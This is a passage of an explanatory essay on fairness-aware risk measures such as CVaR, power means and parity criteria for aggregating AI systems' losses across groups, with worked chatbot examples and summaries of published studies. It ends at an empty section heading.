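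A committee split between two rules, CVaR at α = 0.4 and an equal mix of the average and the worst-group loss, could score each chatbot by whichever rule gives the higher figure. A would get 8, B 6 and C 9. This compromise is coherent and law-invariant but not spectral, because A and C are comonotonic and their scores add up to 17, while the sum of their profiles scores 16.

The theorem assumes a population that can be divided as finely as one likes, but a list of five groups can't be divided this way. *Risk-Averse Stochastic Convex Bandit* (2018) gives a finite version for the spectral case, in which the measure is a weighted average of finitely many CVaRs.

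Subadditivity, which requires that the score of a combined profile never exceed the sum of the separate scores, is open to dispute. A group that suffers both missed emergencies and needless referrals may suffer more harm than the sum of what each would cause alone. A coherent measure must be subadditive, so it cannot capture this extra harm unless the loss already includes it.

### Power means and independence

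Cousins (2021), in *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning*, started from the economics of welfare instead of finance. Economists have long used axioms to combine people's well-being into one number. Cousins adapted them to losses and called the result "malfare". The axioms lead to the power means,

$$M_p = \Big(\sum_g \pi_g L_g^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p}, \qquad p \ge 1 .$$

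The power mean is the average at *p* = 1 and approaches the worst-group loss as *p* grows. Cousins calls the power means "effectively the only reasonable family", but *Extreme Spectral Risk Measures* reports a good argument that spectral measures are "the only really interesting coherent risk measures".

The two sides disagree about an axiom called independence of unconcerned agents, which requires that a group with the same loss under both systems not affect which system ranks higher. CVaR violates it. Suppose system D fails groups 1 to 4 at rates of 0, 0, 0 and 10%, system E fails them at 0, 0, 6 and 6%, and both fail group 5 at the same rate. CVaR at α = 0.4 averages the two highest of the five rates. If group 5's rate is 0, CVaR is 5% for D and 6% for E, so it favours D. If the rate is 20%, CVaR is 15% for D and 13% for E, so it favours E. This reversal is acceptable to someone who thinks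 a group's claim depends on how many others are worse off, but not to someone who thinks group 5 has nothing at stake in the choice.

For *p* above 1, power means satisfy six of Williamson and Menon's seven axioms and fail only translation invariance. At *p* = 3, the power mean is 7.06 for A and 6 for B, so B ranks better. If doctors adopted a stricter standard that added 10 points to every group's failure rate under both systems, the power mean would be 15.2 for A and 16 for B, so A would rank better. CVaR at α = 0.4 is one point lower for B in both cases.

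Cousins shows that adding ever larger constants makes a power mean behave like the plain average. Counting successes instead of failures can also change the trade-off between groups, and Cousins finds that no choice of constant prevents this in general. Whether that is a flaw depends on how inequality is measured. The ratio of A's failure rate for group 5 to its rate for the other groups falls from six before the change to less than two after it, so someone who measures inequality by ratios may welcome the reversal.

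### Optimised certainty equivalents and scale

Blier-Wong, Lauzier and Van Oosten (2026), in *An axiomatic foundation for optimized certainty equivalents*, gave axioms for a family that generalises Rockafellar and Uryasev's minimisation formula for CVaR:

$$\rho_\ell(Z) = \inf_{m}\big\{\, m + E[\ell(Z-m)] \,\big\}.$$

Here *m* is an amount set aside in advance, and the convex function ℓ penalises the loss it doesn't cover. CVaR is the case where ℓ(x) is x/α for positive *x* and 0 otherwise.

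Two of the axioms are familiar. A loss that is sure to happen gets a score equal to its amount, and spreading losses out around the same average never improves the score. The new axiom, Fair-Coin Compensation, concerns two institutions that toss a coin to decide which takes loss X and which takes loss Y. The toss can add to the risk each one faces. Before the toss, they may agree on a fixed sum that whoever gets X will pay the other. The axiom requires that the best choice of payment remove this added risk. The requirement is natural for banks, but one language group can't compensate another by taking over some of its failures.

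The average plus a multiple of the variance satisfies all three of these axioms but is not monotone, so Blier-Wong and colleagues add monotonicity separately. The axioms also do not require positive homogeneity (F2), which Li and colleagues interpret as making a tenfold increase in error exactly ten times as bad. *The limitations of comonotonic additive risk measures* (2022) notes that some authors consider this property too restrictive.

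The entropic risk measure, (1/γ) log E[exp(γZ)], violates F2, so its ranking can change with the units. With γ = 0.1 and failure rates in percent, A scores 4.95, C 5.28 and B 6.00. Switching to failures per thousand without changing γ reverses the order, with A at 103.9, C at 80.9 and B at 60.0. Dividing γ by ten restores the original order, so the measure is usable, but a value of γ can't be interpreted without its units.

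Adding F2 leaves only mixtures of the average and a single CVaR. A mixture of two different CVaRs fails Fair-Coin Compensation because the two generally require different compensation to remove the extra risk. This excludes most spectral measures, including the one with φ(u) = 2u.

### Why no measure satisfies everyone

Blier-Wong and colleagues single out the entropic measure with the axiom that mixing two losses with the same third loss must not change their ranking. This axiom is much like Cousins's independence, so both rivals to the spectral measures can satisfy independence, though each lacks some other property.

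| Measure | F2, scale | F5, shift | F6, aversity | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | yes | yes | no | yes |
| CVaR and other non-flat spectral measures | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Power mean, *p* above 1 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Entropic measure | no | yes | yes | yes |

Given Cousins's other axioms, no measure can have all four properties. Those axioms, which include independence and F2, allow only the power means. Of these, only the average satisfies F5, and it fails F6.

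Comonotonic additivity conflicts with both power means and the entropic measure. A constant profile is comonotonic with every other profile, so the axiom requires the shift property, which power means lack. Every profile is also comonotonic with itself, so the axiom requires the score to double when all losses double, and the entropic measure does not meet this requirement.

### How much choice remains

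The narrowest family so far consists of mixtures of the average and one CVaR. Every rule in the next table belongs to this family and satisfies F1 to F7 and comonotonic additivity.

| Rule | A | B | C | Order, best first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR, α = 0.8 | 4.50 | 6.00 | 5.50 | A, C, B |
| CVaR, α = 0.6 | 5.33 | 6.00 | 7.00 | A, B, C |
| CVaR, α = 0.4 | 7.00 | 6.00 | 9.00 | B, A, C |
| Worst-group loss | 12.00 | 6.00 | 9.00 | B, C, A |
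| 70% average, 30% worst-group loss | 6.40 | 6.00 | 5.92 | C, B, A |
| 80% average, 20% worst-group loss | 5.60 | 6.00 | 5.48 | C, A, B |

Three systems can be ranked in six ways, and all six rankings appear, so the shared axioms don't determine which of these three chatbots to use. They do rule out value-at-risk and the average plus twice the standard deviation, and they settle comparisons in which one system is at least as good as the other for every group (a simple case of what economists call stochastic dominance).

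Blier-Wong and colleagues rule out the mixtures with a further axiom, Prudence, which concerns the limits of sequences of losses. For a fixed list of five groups, every rule in the table already satisfies Prudence, so it gives no reason to reject the last two rules. Even if it did, CVaR alone could still produce the four orders. Power means produce the same four as *p* rises from 2.1 to 2.4.

In *To Pool or Not To Pool*, Cousins, Kumar and Venkatasubramanian (2024) note that power means, rank-weighted averages, and mixtures of the average and the worst case each follow from their own set of axioms. They conclude that choosing among such functions means choosing a concept of fairness.

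*Extreme Spectral Risk Measures* fills the gap with a one-parameter spectrum,

$$\varphi(u) = \frac{R\,e^{-R(1-u)}}{1-e^{-R}},$$

in which R is the user's own coefficient of risk aversion. Setting R to 1, 2, 3 and 5 gives the first four orders in the table, one after another. An investor can at least try to find out their own R. A health service choosing a chatbot for five groups would first have to decide whose R to use.

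## Should the measure run over groups, settings or single outputs?

An instruction to "use CVaR" is incomplete unless it specifies whether the tail is the worst fraction α of all cases, of the cases within each group, or of the groups themselves. The calculations so far have mostly used groups. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* uses single cases, because the goal there is to keep any individual patient from receiving disastrous care. The choice changes the score and can also change which failures a developer has reason to fix.

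### Three places to put the tail

Suppose two groups are the same size and α = 0.2. In group 1, each case has a loss of 10 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, so the average loss is 1. In group 2, every case has a loss of 2.

Case-level CVaR pools all the cases and averages the losses in the worst 20%. That 20% consists of the 5% of cases with a loss of 10 and another 15% with a loss of 2, so the CVaR is (0.05 × 10 + 0.15 × 2)/0.2 = 4.

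Within-group CVaR takes the mean of each group's tail and then averages those means across groups. The worst 20% of group 1 is half tens and half zeros, so its mean is 5. The tail mean for group 2 is 2, so the average is 3.5.

Group-level CVaR first averages within each group. Group 2 has the higher average and contains more than 20% of the population, so it makes up the entire 20% tail and the CVaR is 2.

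Suppose the developer has time for one repair. It can halve the severity of group 1's rare failures, from 10 to 5, or halve group 2's constant loss, from 2 to 1.

| Measure | Before | Group 1's rare failures halved | Group 2's constant loss halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 1.5 | 1.25 | 1.0 |
| Case-level CVaR | 4.0 | 2.75 | 3.25 |
| Within-group CVaR, averaged | 3.5 | 2.25 | 3.0 |
| Group-level CVaR | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

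Case-level CVaR captures the complaint of a person who suffered the loss of 10, whatever their group. Reducing that person's loss does not improve group-level CVaR, because they are in group 1, which has the lower average loss. Group-level CVaR instead captures group 2's complaint that its members get worse service on average.

Within-group CVaR addresses the complaint that a system is erratic among people of the same group. But averaging it across groups ignores inequality between them. If group 1 always lost 0 and group 2 always lost 4, the average would be 2, which is better than the 3 that would result if everyone lost 3. Under the other two compositions, the equal losses score better. *Quantile Risk Control* (2022) avoids this problem by keeping the groups' figures separate. In one experiment, it ranks applicants, splits them by their families' financial status and evaluates CVaR for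 each half.

Another remedy is to add a penalty for the difference. Dentcheva and Tian (2026), in *Fairness in multi-class multi-group classification problems via contextual coherent risk measures*, apply one risk measure to the cases inside each group and a second across the groups. For two groups with shares π₁ and π₂ and internal risks ρ₁ and ρ₂, the second measure can be

$$\pi_1\rho_1 + \pi_2\rho_2 + \kappa\,\pi_1\pi_2\,|\rho_1-\rho_2|, \qquad 0 \le \kappa \le 1 .$$

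With κ = 1 and internal risks of 5 and 2, the score is 3.5 + 0.25 × 3 = 4.25. Dentcheva and Tian prove that such a composition is coherent if every layer is, so coherence is no reason to prefer one composition over another. Law invariance does distinguish between them if it is applied to people instead of groups. When two people in different groups swap losses, case-level CVaR stays the same, but the other two can change.

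With pass-or-fail losses, case-level CVaR adds almost no information to the average, because it equals the overall failure rate divided by α, up to a maximum of 100%. The three chatbots from the earlier sections have average failure rates of 4% (A), 6% (B) and 4.6% (C). At α = 0.4, their case-level CVaRs are 10%, 15% and 11.5%, which gives the same order as the average, whereas group-level CVaR at the same α put B first. Most of the safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed rely on pass-or-fail proportions. Their designers would need either groups or graded losses for CVaR to rank systems differently from the average.

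### When nobody knows the groups

Case-level CVaR needs no group labels, which matters when a developer doesn't know its users' incomes, illnesses or first languages. At tail fraction α, it is an upper bound on the average loss of every group that makes up at least a share α of the population. Let X be the loss on a random case and G any group with share π_G ≥ α. For every threshold *t*,

$$E[X\mid G] \;\le\; t + E[(X-t)_+\mid G] \;=\; t + \frac{E[(X-t)_+\mathbf{1}_G]}{\pi_G}$$

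$$\le\; t + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,E[(X-t)_+] .$$

The first line holds because a loss never exceeds *t* plus its excess over *t*. The second holds because the excess inside G is part of the total excess, and π_G is at least α. By Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, minimising the last expression over *t* gives CVaR. *Alpha and Prejudice* (2024) gives the version for a data set of N examples, where the worst-off group's average loss is at most the mean of the Nα largest losses.

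The bound covers groups that nobody has thought of, which is why Royset recommends risk measures over all individuals. But it can be very loose. In the two-group example, each group is half the population, so case-level CVaR at α = 0.5 bounds both groups' averages. That CVaR is 2.8, while the worse group's true average is 2. Chatbot A has a 4% overall failure rate, so the bound on the failure rate for any group with at least 5% of patients is 0.04/0.05, or 80%.

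No tighter bound would be valid without more information, because the worst 5% of cases is a possible group. But its members may have nothing in common except that the system did badly on them. Oren, Sagawa and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling*, met this problem in training models to predict text. The hardest sentences in a corpus include ungrammatical ones. In their toy example, minimising CVaR over sentences leads a model to treat an ungrammatical sentence as no less likely than the valid ones. They therefore applied CVaR to topics instead of sentences.

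Some of the largest case-level losses also come from bad luck. If a patient has an 80% chance of recovery, a forecast of 80% is as good as a forecast can be, but it still incurs a high loss when the patient doesn't recover. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* works through a similar case with the usual logarithmic loss and finds that, when only losses above a threshold of 0.5 count, the best forecast is about 61% for a true probability of 80%. A developer who minimises case-level CVaR may therefore get a model that makes underconfident forecasts.

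### Choosing which attributes can vary

Li and colleagues define a measure that lies between the group and the single case. The user picks a set of attributes V, such as age and race. The worst-case subpopulation performance is the highest average loss of any subpopulation that makes up at least a share α of the whole, where subpopulations may differ only in their mix of V. Among people with the same V, cases keep their natural proportions. In symbols,

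$$W_\alpha = \text{CVaR}_\alpha\big(E[X\mid V]\big).$$

The measure is group-level CVaR if V is just the group label, and case-level CVaR if V describes the whole case, including the correct answer. Adding attributes to V never lowers the measure. In the two-group example, suppose a quarter of group 1 has a rare symptom and all of that group's failures fall on those patients, so they face a 40% chance of a loss of 10. If V includes both the group and the symptom, the measure is 3.25, between the group-level value of 2 and the case-level value of 4.

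The choice of V also determines whether the measure counts bad luck as poor performance. If V contains all the information the model has about a patient but not the outcome, the measure averages over recovery and non-recovery before selecting the tail, and the true probability is again the best forecast.

Li and colleagues applied the measure to models that predict doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, for 4,788 patients. Errors varied much more across combinations of age and race than across either attribute alone. When V was the full set of patient features, the loss on the worst 5% was up to six times the average, and all four types of model did much worse.

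In a second test, the choice of model depended on the measure. Four classifiers of satellite images had similar accuracy, about 60%, on images from before 2014. A DenseNet trained with an extra penalty had the lowest average loss on these images, at 2.44. A model built on CLIP, which was trained on 400 million image-caption pairs, had an average loss of 2.78 but did much better on the worst subpopulations by location, time and weather. On images from 2016 to 2018, the CLIP model had a lower average loss than the DenseNet, 2.84 against 2.94, and a much lower loss on images from Africa, 3.08 against 4.46. Choosing by the tail measure instead of the average would therefore have given the better model for later use, though this is one data set with four models.

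### How drawing the groups changes the answer

A merged group's loss lies between the losses of its parts, so merging can lower the worst-group loss but never raise it. Chatbot A fails 2% of the time for groups 1 to 4 and 12% for group 5, while chatbot B fails 6% of the time for every group. If a report merges groups 3, 4 and 5, which are the same size, A's failure rate for the merged group is 5.3%. A then appears better than B for every reported group, so no monotonic measure applied to the merged figures can rank B first.

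Splitting results by one attribute at a time may not be enough to reveal a problem. Suppose a chatbot serves English and Spanish speakers in two hospitals, with equal numbers in each of the four combinations. It never fails English speakers in the first hospital or Spanish speakers in the second, but it fails 12% of the time in each of the other two combinations. Each language and each hospital then has a 6% failure rate, so the disparity is visible only in the combinations. Dentcheva and Tian cite earlier work showing that a model can be fair on each attribute and "maximally unfair" across intersections. The order of calculation also matters. In the chatbot example, averaging over hospitals and then taking the worse language gives 6%, while taking the worse language in each hospital and then averaging gives 12%.

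Splitting the data into more groups isn't always better. If every case becomes its own group, group-level CVaR becomes case-level CVaR, and with pass-or-fail losses the worst-group failure rate is 100% for any system that ever fails. Long before that, groups become too small for reliable estimates. *Multi-Group Fairness Evaluation via Conditional Value-at-Risk Testing* (2023) addresses this by replacing the largest performance gap among many groups with a CVaR of the gaps, so that one tiny group need not determine the result.

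Attributes such as age or income are also hard to divide into groups, since any cut-off is partly arbitrary. In *Robust Mixture Models for Algorithmic Fairness Under Latent Heterogeneity*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) let an algorithm find the groups while it trains the model. The learned groups need not match any that a patient or a regulator would recognise, so Liu and colleagues check the results on separately defined intersectional groups. A low loss for the worst learned group does not guarantee a low loss for, say, older Spanish-speaking women. Naming the groups before the test also prevents a developer from merging them in a way that hides a failure.

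### The same advice for different users

Some relevant groups do not appear in the system's inputs or outputs. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) asked three language models 48 questions about health and money, six on each of eight themes. The questions contained no personal details. People with professional experience in health care or financial advice wrote profiles of imaginary users with low, medium or high vulnerability, and the researchers kept three per level for each theme. Another model, OpenAI's o3, rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, first for a generic user and then for the user in a given profile. A score of 5 means "safe" and 3 means "somewhat unsafe".

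| Model and subject | No profile | Low vulnerability | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, finance | 5.04 | 5.76 | 4.90 | 3.22 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, finance | 4.91 | 5.60 | 4.65 | 3.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, finance | 4.62 | 5.36 | 4.36 | 2.86 |
| GPT-5, health | 5.08 | 5.36 | 4.54 | 3.03 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, health | 5.06 | 5.33 | 4.18 | 2.88 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, health | 4.98 | 5.12 | 4.01 | 2.82 |

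The answers in each row are identical, so the differences come entirely from who would act on them. One profile describes a 17-year-old who has recently regained weight after anorexia. Asked how to lose weight without a gym, a model recommended a calorie deficit and weighing oneself once or twice a week. This is ordinary advice for most adults, but it could trigger a relapse in her. The answer mentioned a history of disordered eating only in a note at the end.

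An average over users would hide most of this. If the three levels of vulnerability were equally common, GPT-5's mean finance score would be 4.63, only 0.4 below its score without profiles, while its score for highly vulnerable users is 1.8 below. The three models rank in the same order in every column, so here the grouping matters less for choosing a model than for deciding whether any of them is safe enough to release.

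The size of the drop is uncertain. Kempermann and colleagues did not check o3's ratings against human experts' ratings, and their instructions allowed it to score one point lower for highly vulnerable users and one point higher for users with low vulnerability. That rule could account for much of the gap. The profiles are also not a representative sample of users, so the study can't supply the group shares that an average or a CVaR would need.

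When the researchers added five personal facts about the user to the questions, scores for highly vulnerable users rose from about 3 to almost 4, but a gap of about a point remained. A test can therefore miss the problem even if its prompts contain realistic personal details, unless the evaluator also knows who is asking. *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (2025) builds a benchmark, U-SafeBench, on the same idea and uses it to test 18 language models.

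### Why deployment contexts are different

A health service can count how many of its patients speak each language, so when the measure runs over groups like these, α sets how small a group it protects. A developer usually can't count the hospitals, tasks or topics that its system will encounter next year, because the mix depends on who adopts it. When the measure runs over contexts like these, α is a forecast of how far the mix may shift, since CVaR covers any mix in which no context's share grows by more than a factor of 1/α.

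Oren and colleagues' experiment shows how large that factor may have to be. They trained a language model on text that was 10% restaurant and business reviews and 90% news, then tested it on reviews alone. The share of reviews rose tenfold, so only an α of 0.1 or less would formally cover the change. Perplexity on reviews, a measure of how badly the model predicts them, was 43 after ordinary training on the mixture and 32 after training on reviews alone. Training on the mixture with CVaR over topics reduced it by 5.5 points from 43. The method also reduced perplexity by 4 points on hotel reviews from another website, which were not in the training mixture and for which it offers no guarantee.

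Contexts can also differ in difficulty. News is less predictable than restaurant reviews, so a tail measure of raw losses would concentrate on news even where the model had little left to learn. Oren and colleagues therefore subtracted an estimate of the lowest achievable loss for each topic. A comparison of hospitals might need a similar correction if one of them treats much sicker patients. The correction is riskier for groups of people. If the baseline for Zulu comes from a model trained on very little Zulu, it will be too high, and subtracting it will hide a fixable failure.

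A developer can also choose not to deploy a system in a particular context. If chatbot A failed 12% of the time at one hospital and 2% of the time everywhere else, that hospital could decline to use it. But if the 12% rate applies to speakers of one language in every hospital, withholding the chatbot from them means refusing them a service that everyone else receives.

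## How does aggregating losses differ from requiring equal performance?

Many fairness researchers start from parity, the requirement that a system perform equally well for every group, rather than from a risk measure. The two approaches often favour the same system, but they conflict when a developer can close a performance gap between groups only by making the system worse for the group it serves best.

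### What parity requires

Suppose a program reads patients' messages and flags the urgent ones. Each of the common parity criteria requires some rate to be the same in every group:

| Criterion | What must be equal across groups |
|---|---|
| Equal error rates | The share of all patients whom the program classifies wrongly |
| Equal opportunity | The share of urgent patients whom it flags (the true positive rate) |
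| Equalised odds | The true positive rate, and also the share of non-urgent patients whom it flags (the false positive rate) |
| Demographic parity | The share of all patients whom it flags |

The criteria can give different results. For example, two groups might each have 100 patients, 50 of them urgent cases. If the program's only errors are ten missed urgent cases in group 1 and ten false alarms in group 2, both groups have an error rate of 10%. But the true positive rate is 80% in group 1 and 100% in group 2, so the program satisfies the first criterion and violates the other three.

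Williamson and Menon define perfect fairness as a flat risk profile, in which every group has the same average loss. If every error has a loss of 1, this means equal error rates. If the profile also covers only urgent patients, it means equal opportunity. Demographic parity is a different kind of requirement because it compares the share of patients flagged in each group, whether or not the flags are correct.

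Exact equality is rarely achievable on new data, so developers usually limit the gap between the highest and lowest rates, or the ratio of one to the other. The ratio depends on whether they count failures or successes. If two groups have failure rates of 2% and 8%, the ratio of the lower to the higher is 0.25, but the ratio for their success rates, 92% and 98%, is 0.94. With more than two groups, this ratio ignores every group between the highest and lowest, as Dentcheva and Tian point out.

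A system can do well on a risk measure without performing equally across groups, as Liu and colleagues point out for the worst-group loss. A system with failure rates of 0% and 3% for two groups has a lower worst-group loss than one that fails 4% of the time for both, but only the second performs equally for the two groups.

### Closing a gap without helping anyone

Suppose the two groups are equal in size and a developer changes the system so that one group's failure rate rises from 2% to 8% while the other's stays at 8%. This is levelling down, because it closes the gap without helping either group.

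| Score | Rates of 2 and 8 | Rates of 8 and 8 | Verdict on the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap | 6 | 0 | Better |
| Average | 5 | 8 | Worse |
| CVaR, α = 0.8 | 5.75 | 8 | Worse |
| Spectral, φ(u) = 2u | 6.5 | 8 | Worse |
| CVaR, α = 0.5 or below | 8 | 8 | No difference |
| Worst-group loss | 8 | 8 | No difference |

A strictly increasing spectrum always gives the better-off group some weight, so the score gets worse when that group is harmed. CVaR does so only if the tail is larger than the worse-off group, which here means an α above 0.5. Levelling down doesn't change the worst-group loss, so that measure gives a developer no reason to do it or to avoid it. A lexical rule fixes this by comparing the worst groups first and, if they tie, the next-worst. Here it prefers the original system, where the better-off group's loss is 2 rather than 8. Giving the average a small weight also works.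 With 90% of the weight on the worst-group loss and 10% on the average, the original system scores 7.7 and the changed one scores 8.

Parity alone can approve of a useless system. A program that never flags anyone satisfies equal opportunity, equalised odds and demographic parity perfectly.

### The published critique

In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023), Brent Mittelstadt, Sandra Wachter and Chris Russell argue that many fairness methods level down in practice. One of their examples is cancer screening, where a developer can equalise detection rates by missing more cancers in the better-served group. They also ran tests with Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360, two widely used software toolkits for reducing gaps between groups.

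Later work supports this. *Fairness-informed Pareto Optimization* (2026) tested whether models for three classification tasks were Pareto efficient, meaning that no other model does better for one group without doing worse for another. As the penalty for unfairness grew, the trained models moved well away from Pareto efficiency, so a developer could have done better for at least one group without doing worse for the others.

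A real deployment raises a similar concern. Meta adjusted its ad delivery to comply with a legal settlement over discrimination, and *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) tested the result with real ads. Meta's system reduced disparities on the settlement's metrics, but it also raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people saw ads for opportunities. The metrics did not prevent this because they did not require the total number of views to hold steady.

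*The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026) compares the two aims in a mathematical model where a decision-maker sets a separate acceptance threshold for each group. Giving fairness more weight never lowers any group's acceptance rate if fairness means doing better for the worst-off group, but it can lower the advantaged group's rate if fairness means a smaller gap between groups. The first result relies on each group's loss depending only on its own threshold. When groups share one model, helping one group may harm another.

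Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell propose minimum rate constraints, which require performance for every group to reach a stated level. Applied to failure rates, such a constraint caps the worst-group loss. If the cap is 5%, a system with failure rates of 2% and 8% for two groups violates it, as does a system with 8% for both. A system with rates of 2% and 5% meets the cap, as does one with 5% for both, so the developer needs a second rule, such as the lowest average, to choose between them.

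Another remedy keeps the equality requirement and adds a baseline level of performance for each group. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) shows that this combination makes it impossible to level down the better-off group. In the example, the baseline could be that group 1's failure rate must not rise above 2%. But if nobody can build a system that fails group 2 only 2% of the time, every available system breaks the combined rule.

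Parity has the same problem when it is based on a different theory of justice. A designer who cares only that people get acceptable service might require the share of people who get it to be equal in every group. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) notes that a developer could satisfy this requirement by lowering the share in all groups.

### Why equality might still matter

The philosopher Derek Parfit made the objection to levelling down well known in the 1990s. One of several egalitarian replies is that equal rates of 8% can be better in one respect, equality, but worse overall. Someone who takes this view values equality without recommending levelling down.

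A second reply concerns how the inequality arose. If a hospital neglected one group when it built its program, it wronged that group, and good performance for other people doesn't undo the wrong. On this view, the gap is evidence of an injustice, even if nobody should train a system to minimise it. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* similarly treats group fairness criteria as checks for structural injustice, a more modest role than defining the best distribution.

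The law sometimes accepts levelling down as well, and Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell discuss two examples from the US Supreme Court. In *Heckler v. Mathews* (1984), the Court said that a government can provide equal treatment either by withdrawing a benefit from the favoured group or by extending it to the other. In *Palmer v. Thompson* (1971), it allowed Jackson, Mississippi, to close its public swimming pools instead of opening them to black and white residents together. *Palmer* is an uncomfortable precedent for anyone who defends levelling down as a form of respect.

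Levelling down one group may help another. If two groups compete for a fixed number of job interviews, lower ratings for strong candidates in one group improve the other group's chances. A risk profile that records only rating errors omits this benefit, so the loss needs correcting before anyone chooses a risk measure. This argument is weak for medical advice, because giving one patient bad advice doesn't help another.

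### A risk measure as an average plus a penalty

Someone who values equality but rejects levelling down needs to decide how much equality is worth. Williamson and Menon's framework gives a way to express the answer. They call a system approximately fair if its group losses have a small deviation, which is any suitable measure of how far the losses are from equal. They then add the deviation to the average:

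$$\rho(Z) = E[Z] + D(Z).$$

Every risk measure that satisfies the axioms can be written as the average loss plus a penalty D, where D is the measure minus the average. For CVaR at α = 0.4, the three chatbots score 4 + 3 = 7 for A, 6 + 0 = 6 for B and 4.6 + 4.4 = 9 for C. B has the highest average loss but the lowest total, because its penalty is zero.

With two equal groups, the split shows exactly where the two approaches meet. Let their losses be *a* and *b*, with *a* ≤ *b*. The shift and scale axioms give

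$$\rho(a,b) = a + (b-a)\,\rho(0,1) = \frac{a+b}{2} + c\,(b-a), \qquad c = \rho(0,1) - \tfrac12 .$$

So every such measure is the average plus a fixed multiple *c* of the gap. As noted earlier, a monotonic measure can add at most one standard deviation to the average. One standard deviation is half the gap here, so *c* is at most 1/2. In the table above, *c* is 0 for the average, 1/8 for CVaR at α = 0.8, 1/4 for the spectral measure and 1/2 for the worst-group loss.

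If the better-off group's failure rate rises by one point, the average rises by half a point and the penalty falls by *c*. The score therefore gets worse if *c* is below one half, stays the same if it is one half, and improves if it is above one half. An egalitarian who never wants to reward levelling down can choose any *c* up to one half. One who thinks greater equality sometimes justifies making the better-off group worse off needs a larger *c*, which violates monotonicity.

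A limit on the gap between failure rates doesn't fix how many extra failures are acceptable for each point the gap narrows. If group 2's failure rate can't go below 8%, a maximum gap of three percentage points forces group 1's rate up to at least 5%, however much that harms group 1. A penalty on the gap would have the same result only if the developer raised its weight, *c*, above one half.

### What happened when researchers trained on these objectives

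Williamson and Menon tested CVaR on a synthetic data set and on UCI Adult, a set of census records used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The groups in the census data were men and women. They trained simple linear models with nine tail fractions, from 0.9 down to 0.1, on 100 random splits of the data, with 80% for training and 20% for testing. They compared these models with a standard support vector machine (SVM), a common type of classifier, and with a method by Michele Donini and colleagues that constrains the gap directly.

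As the tail fraction fell, both accuracy and the gap in true positive rates fell. Williamson and Menon judged CVaR competitive with Donini's method, though they compared the full trade-offs on only one split. Levelling down would also produce a smaller gap and lower accuracy, and the gap alone doesn't show which group's rate changed. CVaR's monotonicity doesn't rule out levelling down here, because the models minimised a smooth training loss, while the gap was measured in true positive rates.

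Five of the nine settings were also the same training problem. The published training formula weights the two groups equally, so it equals the worst-group loss at every tail fraction of 0.5 or below.

Dentcheva and Tian's 2026 experiments involve more groups. Their objective adds a third layer to the ones for cases and groups described earlier. This layer covers the possible true answers, such as "insured" and "not insured", and extends an idea from their 2025 paper, *Robust and Fair Multi-Class Classification via Systemic Risk*. Each of the three layers is an average plus a penalty. For two equal groups, the strongest penalty they allow between groups gives *c* = 1/4, so that penalty never rewards levelling down.

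In their test of overlapping groups, models predicted whether a person had public health insurance. They trained each model on 20,000 people from California, tested it on 5,000 people from each of eight states, including California, and repeated this 100 times. Sex and race together defined ten groups. The fairness score is the lowest group's true positive rate divided by the highest, so 1 means equal rates. The F1 score measures accuracy by balancing missed cases against false alarms.

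| Method | Fairness ratio | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SVM | 0.565 | 0.670 |
| Dentcheva and Tian | 0.665 | 0.669 |
| Limit on the covariance between group and prediction | 0.563 | 0.667 |
| Equal-opportunity constraint | 0.530 | 0.656 |

The explicit equal-opportunity constraint produced a less equal result than ordinary training. Dentcheva and Tian suggest that it overfitted because some groups had very few positive cases in the training data. Their own method raised the ratio in all eight states. Its average F1 score barely changed because gains in five states offset losses in three. The score rose from 0.627 to 0.651 in California, for example, and fell from 0.675 to 0.640 in Texas.

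These figures are weaker evidence for penalising inequality between groups than they seem. A statistical test rejected equal true positive rates in 8.0% of cases for the ordinary SVM and 6.4% for the new method. Chance alone would produce about 5% even if the rates were equal, so much of the apparent inequality could be noise from small groups. When Dentcheva and Tian varied the penalties on the same data, with sex and race as separate groupings, penalising inequality between groups had almost no effect, and the improvement came from penalising inequality between the insured and the uninsured.

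The census data provide a better test because their groups differ more in the share of high earners. Raising the group penalty from zero to its maximum increased the fairness ratio from 0.851 to 0.950 for sex and from 0.764 to 0.839 for race, with almost no change in F1. Levelling down would normally reduce accuracy, so it probably doesn't explain most of this gain.

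## How much more should the worse-off count?

The axioms leave open how steeply the weights in a spectral measure should rise from the best-served group to the worst-served. Economists and moral philosophers have argued since the 1950s about a similar choice in judging how welfare is distributed among people. They work with utilities, which measure how good an outcome is for the person who has it, so a higher utility is better, whereas a higher loss is worse.

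### Choosing from behind a veil

Suppose someone must choose a policy for a society without knowing which of its members they will turn out to be. They can't favour their own position, so their choice may reveal which policy is fair. Philosophers call this condition the veil of ignorance. Buchak (2017), in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, builds an argument on it from five premises:

1. People behind the veil agree on how good each position is for the person who occupies it.
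2. They assign an equal chance to being each member of society.
3. They follow a decision rule that lets them give extra weight to worse possibilities.
4. They are as risk-averse as a reasonable person can be.
5. Their preferences under these conditions determine which distribution society should choose.

Buchak concludes that the interests of worse-off people should count for more, but everyone's interests should count for something. She calls this view relative prioritarianism, and its formal version is rank-weighted utilitarianism.

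The policy people would choose behind the veil depends on their decision rule. Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, accepts that they have an equal chance of being anyone but has them maximise expected utility, the mean of the possible utilities weighted by their probabilities. With *n* people, each position has a probability of 1/*n*, so expected utility equals average utility in society. In Buchak's account of John Rawls, people behind the veil have no basis for assigning probabilities, so they use maximin, which judges each policy by its worst possible outcome. They therefore choose the policy that is best for the worst-off.

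### Three values for one policy

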